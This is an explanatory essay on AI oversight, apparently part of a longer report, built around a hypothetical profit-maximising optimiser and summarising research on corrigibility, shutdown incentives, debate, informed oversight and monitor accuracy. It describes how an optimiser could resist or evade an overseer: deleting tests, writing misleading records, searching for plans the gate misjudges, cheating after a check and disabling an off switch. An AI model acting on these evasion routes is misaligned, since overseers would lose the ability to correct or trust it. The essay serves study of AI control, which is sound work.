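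Bengio estimates that training a full-scale Scientist AI from scratch would cost billions of dollars. LawZero has much less than that, though its funding has grown quickly. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) put the support from the governments of Canada and Germany at C$300 million. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had also donated computing resources for training and testing the main components. Bengio thinks LawZero can afford a proof of concept, which could persuade companies or governments to pay for the rest. The 2026 safety argument proposes experiments but reports none, so the idea that honesty doesn't reduce capability is still a prediction.

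The full system may arrive too late, so Bengio proposes building the guardrail first, by adapting an existing model, and strengthening the guarantees if time allows. He expects the agent version to take years rather than months. Even a rough guardrail could be useful as a second opinion, because developers would have trained it differently from the agent it checks, so the two might be less likely to share faults.

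Wiblin argued for working on today's methods instead. If simple fixes could cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would do four times as much good as a perfect method that then cut it from 10% to zero. Bengio replied that people can do both, and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable. He is right that the work on Scientist AI would cost only a fraction of what AI companies already spend. But the company's directors have to decide about the solvent using the predictors available now, and none of them has LawZero's guarantee.

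## How does a utility maximiser respond to being overseen?

The optimiser will treat any predictor the directors install as one more fact that affects profit. It can work within the overseer's limits or try to defeat them, for example by rerouting payments, deleting well tests or getting the overseer to cooperate.

Suppose complying gives the optimiser a utility of c. Resisting gives it r if it works, with probability p, and f if it fails. The expected utility of resisting is pr + (1 − p)f, which is more than c when

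p > (c − f) / (r − f)

Suppose utility is profit in millions. The optimiser can earn 10 with the overseer in place, and a failed attempt to remove the overseer leads to shutdown and earns 0. If it could earn 1,000 without the overseer, an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 10/1,000, or 1%, so the overseer has to defeat at least 99% of attempts. If it could earn only 12, the threshold is about 83%, and defeating one attempt in five is enough to deter it.

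Shulman (2010) made a similar point about conflict between AIs and people in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. Lowering an AI's chance of winning also gives it less motive to fight.

An overseer can lower the threshold by raising false alarms or by being lenient. If false alarms cut the optimiser's permitted profit from 10 to 2, the threshold falls from 83% to 17%. If the optimiser loses nothing when an attempt fails, f equals c and the threshold is zero, so any chance of success is worth taking. This happens when a gate simply refuses a bad plan and waits for the next one.

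The optimiser acts on its own estimate of p. If it overrates its chances, it will probably resist too early and fail, which at least warns the directors. If its estimate is accurate, it will comply until its chances pass the threshold, so years of good behaviour may show only that its chances are still too low.

### Giving the optimiser less to gain

The directors could raise the threshold by giving the optimiser a bounded goal. For example, if its utility equals profit in millions up to 12 and stays at 12 beyond that, r can't be more than 12. The company can ask for another 12 million next year.

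The cap doesn't completely remove the incentive to seize control, because a plan that respects the overseer may still fall short of the cap. If such a plan has a 99% chance of earning the full 12 million and otherwise earns nothing, c is 11.88 and the threshold is 99%. An optimiser with a 99.9% chance of seizing control and then securing its 12 million would still try. A bounded goal is therefore poor protection against an optimiser that is almost sure to win, though it works well against one that might lose.

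Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, add a penalty for changing the world:

U = u − μR

Here u is a bounded goal, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. To define R, they compare the world in which the AI is on with one in which a chance fault stopped it from starting. One version describes each world by billions of varied facts V, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest change that the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts:

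R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

If seizing control would push R close to 1 and μ is 50, the optimiser's utility from success is about 12 − 50 = −38. It would do better to comply even if success were certain. Without the cap on u, a large enough profit could outweigh the penalty.

The designers also have to choose μ. They could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no useful range. The AI might stay idle through a million small reductions and become dangerous at the next. Even good advice can have a large impact once people act on it.

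They therefore suggest exempting one output channel, so that the penalty discourages the AI from influencing the world in any other way. This suits a gate, because the company's optimiser would have a reason to leave the bank accounts and the well database alone, and the overseer could concentrate on reading its plans. But the penalty wouldn't make the solvent plan safer, since the plan arrives through the exempt channel.

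Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a way to limit the message itself. An AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and if the AI is switched off, a randomly chosen share is recommended instead. The AI's recommendation must leave the world much as it would be if the random choice had been the best share. The company could use its optimiser in this way to choose among a thousand suppliers that its chemists have already approved.

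Some problems remain. The AI calculates R with its own model of the world, so an AI that can modify itself might change the calculation. Several low-impact AIs could also together have a large impact.

### Paying the optimiser to accept shutdown

Designers could instead keep the ambitious goal and compensate the agent for being stopped. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study this in *Corrigibility* for an agent with a shutdown button. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off.

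A fixed payment doesn't work. If the agent expects 10 from carrying on and 4 from shutting down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutdown pays 15, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. *Utility indifference*, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the payment to match what the agent expects. When someone presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus

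E(normal utility | no press) − E(shutdown utility | press)

On average, the agent then gets the same utility from being shut down as from carrying on. In the threshold formula, c rises to equal r, so the agent won't give up anything to prevent a press of the shutdown button.

But Soares and colleagues prove that it won't give up any utility to preserve its shutdown system either. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery and can gain one unit of utility by leaving out the code that makes the machines obey the button. It will leave the code out even if the result would be a million units worse after a press, because the adjustment makes up the loss. The company's optimiser would likewise have no reason to make the programs on its rented computers obey the overseer.

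The agent also plans as if nobody will press the button, which leads it to "manage the news". Suppose it gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, an unpressed button means heads, so it values this plan at 10. Such an optimiser might gamble the company's money and arrange to be shut down if it loses. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix this, but considered the problem of successors harder.

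The details of the compensation also matter. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a naive version in which an agent that reaches the point where someone might press the button receives the utility it would expect from carrying on. Such an agent can still gain by never reaching that point, for instance if it can use the button's hardware for something else.

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which indifference does work. People have to stay vigilant, and the agent must still be able to obey, no matter what it has done before. Obeying includes shutting down any agents it has created. This is a lot to assume of an optimiser that can send email and spend money. The overseer could help by refusing any action that starts a program the agent can't stop.

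### A reason to want oversight

At best, indifference stops an agent from resisting oversight. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with a positive reason to accept it. The robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks, and the person approves only good plans, the expected value is 7. Leaving the off switch alone and asking is therefore worth 6 more than acting at once.

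The robot can also defer to an imperfect judge. If the person decides correctly with probability q, asking is worth 7q − 6(1 − q), which is more than 1 when q is above about 54%. But if the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, q has to be above 98%. If it is certain, it will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

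A large capability gap weakens the optimiser's incentive to defer. If the optimiser understands the solvent far better than the overseer does, it has less to learn from the overseer's decision.

The robot's uncertainty also has to be about the right thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know how. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Even an agent that learns from people's corrections has an incentive to manipulate those people into removing limits on its score, according to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019).

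The company's optimiser is certain that its goal is to maximise profit, so it lacks the robot's useful doubt about what to pursue. The off-switch result applies better to the overseer, which tries to serve the directors but can't be sure what they want. This uncertainty gives the overseer a reason to refer hard cases to the directors, as long as they are good judges of those cases.

### What agents learn from being overridden

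An agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid an overseer without knowing that one exists. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, someone shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would prefer it to go out.

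Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so before. This can depend on a detail of the agent's learning rule. After each step, the agent updates its estimate of how good the step was, partly from the value of the situation it has reached. To calculate that value, the *Q-learning* algorithm uses the best action available, while *Sarsa* uses the action the agent actually takes, even if a supervisor forced it. In the rain, Q-learning therefore counts the 1 that the robot could have earned, while Sarsa averages in the zeros. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't, though a small change fixes Sarsa.

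"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves a weaker version of its result for an idealised agent that can learn to do well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. A highly intelligent agent therefore doesn't have to resist interruption. But the proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so it has to ignore some interruptions at first and obeys every one only in the limit. This would be hard to accept if the agent could do serious damage while learning.

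Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this work to many other kinds of override. In one test, an agent can do a task in a simulation, where honest work earns 0 and cheating earns 1, or in reality, where honest work earns 2 and cheating earns 3. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first runs it in the simulation. If it cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same behaviour every time:

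| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Sarsa with the fix | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats | Would try to cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Cheats | 3 |

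Evolution strategies try many versions of an agent and favour those that earn the most reward. The winning version behaved well during the check and cheated afterwards, although nobody had programmed it to deceive. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that earned −3 arguably the best of the four, because they kept getting caught and so exposed the flaw in the reward.

An agent that ignores overrides also ignores some things it should notice. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but doing so made many of its later moves random. An agent trained with Q-learning left its off switch alone but drank the whisky, while one trained with evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Designers can sometimes get good behaviour in both cases by deciding which changes the algorithm treats as overrides and which as ordinary events.

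Langlois and Everitt show that any method that searches for the highest total reward takes overrides into account. The company's optimiser is a maximiser by definition, so it would do this too, as evolution strategies do. The answer is less clear for real systems. Developers often train language-model agents by policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly towards higher reward, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. A capable agent could also read about its overseer and plan around it, whatever its learning rule.

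### An agent that asks for help

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an agent that is overseen only if it asks to be. A fixed AI proposes each action, and a controller attached to it chooses either to act or to ask. At the same time, an overseer chooses either to trust the AI or to check. The overseer can change or stop the action only if the controller asks and the overseer checks.

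The main theorem states that if the agent benefits by switching from asking to acting, the overseer is no worse off. It requires the two sides to be in a *potential game*, in which each side's utility is a shared part plus a private part that its own choices can't affect, so anything the agent gains by changing its own behaviour must come from the shared part. The theorem also requires that the overseer not benefit simply from getting more requests. The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the two sides identical rewards, but the theorem is then almost trivial, because any change that benefits the agent benefits the overseer equally.

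The guarantee weakens quickly if the rewards differ. If each side also has a private reward of up to κ per step, the overseer can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the agent gives the next step relative to the present one. For κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the loss can be as high as 40.

Overman and Bayati tested the idea with a shared reward that penalised unsafe actions heavily and oversight slightly. In a grid world, they put lava across a route that an AI had already learned to take to a goal. The overseer could recognise lava but had no information about the goal, so it corrected the AI by picking safe moves at random. The share of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero, and the AI still reached the goal. They then trained two copies of a language model, one as controller and one as overseer, on simulated office and household tasks. At risky points, the controller requested oversight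 99.4% of the time and the overseer checked 99.8% of the time. At safe points, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

This is good evidence that an overseer can help an agent that is better at the task, if the overseer can recognise danger and the agent has a reason to ask. The company's optimiser has no such reason, because asking about the solvent would risk a profitable plan. Even a well-meaning agent may not ask. Overman and Bayati cite 2025 work by Garber and colleagues, who found that private information can lead aligned agents to resist shutdown. But they also report that Nayebi found a way to satisfy formal criteria for corrigibility by ranking an agent's aims in strict order of priority.

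### Searching without resisting

An optimiser can defeat a gate even if it never resists, much as a strong planner finds the plans that its critic overrates.

Suppose the gate wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If the optimiser's search covers 1,000 harmful plans, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Suppose the search also covers 99,000 harmless plans, all of which the gate approves, but every harmful plan is more profitable than any harmless one because it saves money on safety. A plan picked at random from those approved would have about a 1 in 99,000 chance of being harmful, but the optimiser picks the most profitable one, which has about a 63% chance.

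Real errors aren't independent. If the 1,000 plans are slight variations on one idea, the gate may approve all of them or none, and the risk could be nearer 0.1%. But once the optimiser finds a kind of plan that the gate misjudges, it will have many examples to choose from. An optimiser that can predict the gate's decisions can also search without submitting any plans, so a limit on submissions won't necessarily limit the search.

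Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes an extreme version of this problem. In it, a secretly hostile AI has to describe possible futures honestly but can choose which ones to show. It would look for a *siren world*, which attracts everyone who inspects it but hides terrible suffering in details too complex for them to examine. Armstrong argues that if siren worlds are possible at all, an unlimited search for the future that inspectors like best may find one even without a hostile AI.

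The search may also find what he calls a *marketing world*, where nothing is deliberately hidden but everything serves to impress the inspectors. A world of really happy people would score lower than one designed to look happy, because happy people don't spend all their time proving it. Similarly, the solvent plan that the gate rates highest may produce the most reassuring groundwater report rather than the cleanest groundwater.

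Armstrong proposes optimising less. People could decide what counts as good enough and pick at random from the futures that qualify. Siren worlds score extremely well, but far more futures are merely good, so a random pick would probably avoid the siren worlds. In the company, a simple program should make the random choice, and the optimiser must not decide which plans the program chooses from.

The inspectors could also search fewer futures, though a small random sample may not contain any good ones. Armstrong therefore suggests building the options from decisions that people already think important. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possible futures. A set this small is unlikely to include a siren world, but it probably includes a good future because the decisions are relevant. The argument fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that tries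 to impress the inspectors.

A shorter search may reduce risk much more than it reduces profit. Suppose that the profits of possible plans follow a bell curve, and that one plan in 10 million is both harmful and able to pass the gate. The best of 1,000 plans is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9. Searching a thousand times as many plans increases the best plan's margin over the mean by about half, but it raises the chance of finding a harmful plan that passes from 0.01% to 9.5%. The company would give up much more by searching less if a few rare plans were worth far more than all the rest.

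Soares and colleagues object to relying on a gate. They think it is a mistake to build a system to run a search that would harm its builders if it succeeded, even if the builders expect it to fail. They compare adding a gate to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. It would be better to build an AI that never runs the search, but they found no design that met all their requirements. The directors may also be dealing with an optimiser that somebody else built. If the directors control the search, they can at least confine it to options their chemists understand, so that the gate has fewer harmful plans to catch.

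## Can an overseer judge work it could not have produced?

If the company confines the optimiser to options that its chemists already understand, it gives up the optimiser's most original plans. To use those plans safely, the company needs an overseer that can judge work it couldn't have done itself. Judging such work is sometimes easy. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a few minutes by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. Formal proofs are also often much easier to check than to find.

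The solvent plan is a long argument about chemistry, geology and money, and nobody has written it as a formal proof. The overseer needs another way to use the fact that checking work can be easier than doing it.

### Checking a long argument in small pieces

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful "prover" tries to convince a weak "verifier" that a claim is true, and the verifier chooses what to check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies the idea to a person reviewing an AI's work. In this setting, the AI can be arbitrarily clever, the person can't see inside it, and the person sometimes makes mistakes.

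One of their examples is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement at random, such as a speaker's free times, and checks it against fixed records. Suppose there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks ten of them. Each check then has a 10% chance of exposing a conflict, and 29 checks reduce the chance of missing them all to below 5%. But if the schedule breaks only one requirement, the organiser needs 299 random checks for the same confidence, and it would be quicker to go through all 100 requirements. An overseer faces the same problem when an optimiser hides one harmful step in a long plan.

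Some checks avoid this problem because a single error anywhere is likely to affect the result. Suppose an AI claims that C is the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A verifier can instead choose a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million multiplications. If any entry of C is wrong, the two results will differ at least half the time, so ten comparisons, each with a new random list, leave less than a 0.1% chance of missing the error.

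Zhang and colleagues prove that a reviewer who accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks can keep the chance of ever accepting a false one below any chosen level, whatever the AI does. The reviewer must know in advance how likely each check is to pass a false claim. Adding checks also makes the reviewer more likely to reject true claims. If the AI answers adequately and the reviewer makes no mistake in 98% of rounds, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is about 90% after five rounds but only 36% after 50.

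The guarantee works for schedules and multiplication, where we can calculate how often a check catches an error. Nobody has a comparable figure for questions about groundwater. Splitting up an argument can also make it harder to judge as a whole. In 2020 experiments by William Saunders and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues describe, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their combined verdicts were unreliable.

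### Setting one AI against another

An overseer that doesn't know where to look could get help from another AI. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two strong AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge.

Suppose the optimiser claims that a million recorded solvent spills add up to 40,000 litres, and the overseer has no time to add them up. An opponent disputes the total. The optimiser has to give a subtotal for each half of the records, and the overseer checks that the two subtotals add up to 40,000. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. The opponent picks a half with a wrong subtotal, and the optimiser splits it again. After 20 rounds only one spill is left, and the overseer checks its claimed volume against the record.

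Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides in a debate play perfectly, a judge who can follow only short arguments can get the right answer to any question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take billions of years. With one AI and no opponent, the same judge could confirm only answers that have a short proof.

Perfect play is a strong assumption. If the optimiser can build an argument whose flaw the honest side can't find, both sides will sound confident and the overseer will have no reason to prefer either. The dispute must also narrow to a question the judge can settle. A debate about the solvent might narrow to how fast a certain bacterium works at eight degrees, and nobody may have measured that. According to Zhang and colleagues, more recent theory has reduced the number of human judgements a debate needs to just a few, but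 it treats those judgements as correct by definition.

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the encouraging results come from tests in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When judges had the same material but less ability, debate sometimes did worse than asking the judge directly. An overseer much less capable than the AI it oversees is in the second situation, since it can read the whole solvent plan and still not understand it.

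Jiang and colleagues tried a more cooperative method. Two AI consultants start with different answers and look for the *crux*, the specific point on which their disagreement depends. Either may change its answer. On expert-level exam questions, weak judges chose the right answer 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% after ordinary debates. These results cover questions on which the consultants disagree and at least one of them is right, so choosing between the two answers at random would score 50%, about the same as ordinary debate.

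The cooperative method does better partly because it leaves the judge with less to do. If the judge almost always accepts an answer that both consultants support, then roughly

accuracy = P(both end up right) + P(they still disagree) × q

where q is the judge's chance of picking correctly between two answers. Suppose the consultants agree on the right answer half the time, agree on a wrong one 20% of the time, and otherwise still disagree. A judge who can only guess then scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 65%. A much better judge, with q = 0.8, scores 74%. In an ordinary debate the same two judges would score 50% and 80%.

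Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are broadly honest, and they say that both methods are vulnerable if one isn't. The cooperative method is therefore good for consulting advisers the overseer already trusts, but poor for questioning a profit maximiser, which has no reason to change its mind about a profitable plan. Debate has better incentives in that case because the opponent gains by exposing the profit maximiser, but the company then needs a second AI as able as the first.

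### When the maker knows more than the checker

A smarter overseer would not necessarily solve the problem. Paul Christiano gave an example in which an AI has to draw an original picture and a more intelligent overseer scores the result. The AI can copy an existing picture with a few changes after looking at only that picture, but the overseer would have to compare the result with every picture in the world to be sure it was original. The AI knows how it produced its work but the overseer may not, which Christiano called the *informed oversight* problem.

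The solvent plan could have the same fault. Suppose the optimiser chose this solvent because its breakdown product doesn't show up in the standard well test. The optimiser had to find only one such gap in the tests, but the overseer has to consider all of them.

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, states the requirement more exactly. If the overseer gives an action y the score B(y), and the action's real value is U(y), then the score must be as good an estimate of the value as any that the AI itself could make. Otherwise the AI can predict where the score is too high and aim for those actions. In one of jessicat's examples, an AI solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and hands over only part of its grid. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of its own solutions don't match the part it has received, so it can't tell whether that part belongs to a full solution. In another,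 the AI must produce pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If the overseer can't detect the messages, it has to give every cat picture the same score.

A comment on *Informed oversight*, Arbital's copy of the same page, points out that the Sudoku solver can prove its honesty by revealing the rest of the grid, whereas no short proof can show that a picture has no hidden message. In the Sudoku case, the overseer only has to reward the solver for revealing the grid. A short proof can show that a picture does have a hidden message, so the overseer needs someone to look for one. The same is true of hidden harm in a solvent plan, so a debate with a capable opponent would help the overseer more than another explanation from the optimiser.

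Christiano suggested letting the overseer see how the AI produced its work. This is simple if the AI looked at a particular painting while it drew, but much harder if it memorised the painting during training. Builders could also train the AI to explain itself, but an honest explanation will sometimes lower the AI's score, so the AI has a reason to leave things out.

The overseer could instead refuse whatever it doesn't understand, but this would again give up the most original plans. The rule is also hard to apply, because any plan has some consequences the overseer understands and others it doesn't.

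### How much a record can reveal

There is a mathematical limit on how well an overseer can judge when it sees only a record of what the optimiser did. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) states this limit in terms of *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of harmful cases the overseer blocks and the share of harmless cases it approves. An overseer that blocks everything scores 50%, as does one that decides by coin toss.

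Suppose the overseer sees just one line about well tests in each plan, and that the line is distributed like this:

| Line in the plan | Harmless plans | Harmful plans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No trace found" | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| "Trace found" | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| "Not tested" | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

The *total-variation distance* (TV) between the two kinds of plan is half the sum of the differences, here 0.3. It is 0 if harmful and harmless plans produce each line equally often, and 1 if no line ever appears in both kinds. For any overseer that sees one record,

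balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

so in this case it can't be more than 65%. The best rule is to approve "no trace found", block "not tested" and toss a coin for "trace found". This approves 75% of harmless plans and blocks 55% of harmful ones, an average of exactly 65%.

If harmful and harmless plans produce identical records, even a superintelligent overseer does no better than chance. An optimiser that writes its own records can also make the two kinds of record more alike. Once it learns that the overseer blocks plans marked "not tested", it can write a reassuring line for every plan. A more intelligent overseer reading the same line wouldn't help the company, but sending someone to sample the wells could help a lot.

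Even when harmful and harmless inputs differ, finding the difference may take too much computation. In 2025 Sarah Ball and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some AI models can be given harmful prompts that no outside filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. This doesn't rule out a filter that works on most prompts, a filter that tolerates many false alarms, or an overseer that uses as much computation as the model or can look inside it.

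### Missing what is in plain sight

Xu also measured how close real AI monitors come to the limit. In the tests, an assistant serves several customers, and one of them asks for a personal detail such as a delivery address. The assistant either gives that customer's own detail or leaks another customer's. An AI monitor reads the exchange and decides whether the assistant leaked anything.

In the hardest version, a coin toss decided which of two equally plausible addresses belonged to the customer, so the exchange contained no clue and TV was 0. All nine models scored about 50%, the best possible score. In the easiest version, the leaked detail was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, and TV was 1. A 20-line program that checked whether the value suited the question scored 100%, but the nine models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

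Xu then added one sentence to the instructions, asking whether the value was of the right kind. Among the seven models tested both ways, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same sentence made no difference in the version with no clue, so most of the failure came from not knowing what to look for. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The most capable models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were also well behind the best models of late 2026, so the size of the failure may be out of date, though the mathematical limit still applies.

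When the exchange contained no clue, the only correct answer was that the reply couldn't be verified. Xu offered the models that option, and they chose it 12.6% of the time. One small Llama model approved 98% of leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of harmless replies. An overseer that gives a confident verdict without evidence is dangerous when it decides what to let through, because the directors can't tell that they need more evidence.

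Some of the missing information can come from a second run. Xu repeated the same request with different data in the other customers' accounts. If the answer changes, it must depend on those customers' data. Monitors that saw both runs averaged 90.0% with a rule for comparing them and 65.8% without one. Monitors that had to predict the second run before applying the rule averaged 50.4%, no better than guessing. Their predicted answers matched the real ones only 1.2% of the time, mostly because they repeated the answer they had already seen.

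The company could similarly give its optimiser the same brief twice, once with a description of a strict gate and once without, and compare the plans. This would help most with faults that are differences in behaviour, such as being careful only under observation. But Xu warns that a system that recognises a test can behave well during it. The overseer also has to decide what to compare. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested detail, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks mentioned in passing elsewhere in the reply. When they compared the whole reply, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of harmless replies, because the assistant worded its answers differently each time.

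### Turning a judgement into facts

If overseers do better when told what to check, a program could generate the list of checks. In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn a request into small factual questions and answer them from the record of an agent's actions. A separate program then uses formal logic to check whether the facts satisfy the request.

In one FormalJudge example, a customer wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel booking starting on the day of arrival if the trip includes a flight. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for a total of $750. An AI reading the whole record might see that the trip is within budget and miss the one-day error. FormalJudge extracts the price and the two dates, and the logic program rejects the booking.

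FormalJudge was especially good at detecting deception. The researchers tested it on agents that sometimes invented results when they couldn't finish a task, such as by creating a fake file. Ordinary AI judges were right 78–85% of the time about agents with 7 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), but only 62–71% of the time about agents with 72 billion. With FormalJudge, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, and even a judge with 7 billion parameters was right more than 90% of the time about the largest agents.

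The advantage depends on the type of fault. These are the results for the largest open model as the agent and Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge:

| Task for the judge | Ordinary judge | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Detect invented results | 63% | 94% |
| Detect unsafe use of tools | 57% | 73% |
| Check complex bookings and orders | 59% | 64% |

An invented result leaves evidence, such as a file that the agent should have downloaded but wrote itself. In a separate comparison, elaborate deceptions were easier to detect than simple omissions because they left more traces. This is a problem for the solvent plan, since the optimiser could leave out a test that it expects to go badly.

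The accuracy figures also measure only agreement with strong AIs, because the answers counted as correct came from a vote among three leading models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5 itself. Zhou and colleagues report that most of the remaining mistakes came from the language model, which sometimes listed the wrong requirements or misread the record. The logic program can't correct either kind of mistake. If the optimiser gets a false toxicity figure into the record, FormalJudge's logic will be valid but will rest on that figure.

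### Another model's surprise

An overseer can sometimes detect an error without knowing what to check. A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, take one model's answer and measure how surprising a second model finds it. For an answer of T tokens, to which the second model gives probabilities p₁ to p_T, the score is

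exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T)

The score is 2 if each token has a probability of 50%, and 50 if each has a probability of 2%. In one example, a model is asked when the United States entered the Second World War and confidently answers 1942. A second model gives "1942" a low probability, which is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal would do this 50% of the time. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the second model's surprise did so 73% of the time on average, and the first model's own uncertainty 59%. A bigger difference in ability between the two models didn't make the signal noticeably better on this exam. In one case, a model checked another of the same size from a different family and the figure was 90%, but the checker could answer 72% of the questions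 itself, against 56% for the other model. A stronger checker helped more on questions that required recalling a fact without any options to choose from. On mathematics problems, the signal was only modestly useful.

The method takes little enough compute to run on everything the optimiser writes, and it could help the overseer decide which parts of a plan to examine more closely. It would be weak as the only check on a plan. The tests used only small models, and none of their errors were deliberate. The method also fails when both models make the same mistake. Most importantly, it would flag some plans just for being original and could miss a harmful plan written in familiar language.

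### Judging research

Research proposals are hard to check because they contain few facts to look up and no proof, and they often produce no results for months. An overseer would still have to judge them if the company asked it whether a new training method is safe, or whether a proposed test is good enough to certify its successor.

Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton tested this ability in *TASTE* (August 2026). They gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, only slightly better than guessing, while humans agreed an estimated 77% of the time. A model guessing at random would score about 60% or more on 92 pairs roughly one time in 25, and the best of several such models would do so more often. In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and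 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

The newer models are much more capable in most other ways, so this kind of judgement doesn't seem to improve automatically with the rest. The AI agents that found ways to reduce deception and sycophancy didn't need it, because existing tests scored every attempt. Where no such test exists, an AI may be better at producing a proposal than at recognising a good one, unlike with the Sudoku, where checking a solution is easier than finding it.

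In one example from Xu's study, AI judges failed at this kind of work. Before the final experiments, two leading models reviewed an early version of the test and approved all 40 topics as free of clues. But a simple count showed that the leaked value was the larger or later of the two in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. An imbalance this large would occur by chance about once in 37,000 times. Fixing the fault overturned three of the study's findings.

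The experts' labels in *TASTE* could also be wrong. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) points out that judgements of research ideas often reverse once someone has carried the ideas out. It therefore uses recorded outcomes instead of opinions to determine which of two directions in a long task was better. A model trained to make these choices also chose better on tasks it hadn't seen, and its advice raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%.

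An overseer can therefore learn to judge work that it couldn't do if it has enough past cases with known results. The chemicals company could collect such cases fairly quickly for warehouses and advertising, but not for a solvent that takes six years to reach the wells.

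## Can a chain of overseers reach a much stronger system?

The company's overseer may be unable to judge a far stronger optimiser but able to judge an AI slightly stronger than itself. The directors could then use nested oversight, building a chain in which each overseer certifies a slightly stronger one, until one is strong enough to follow the optimiser's plans.

### Chaining God

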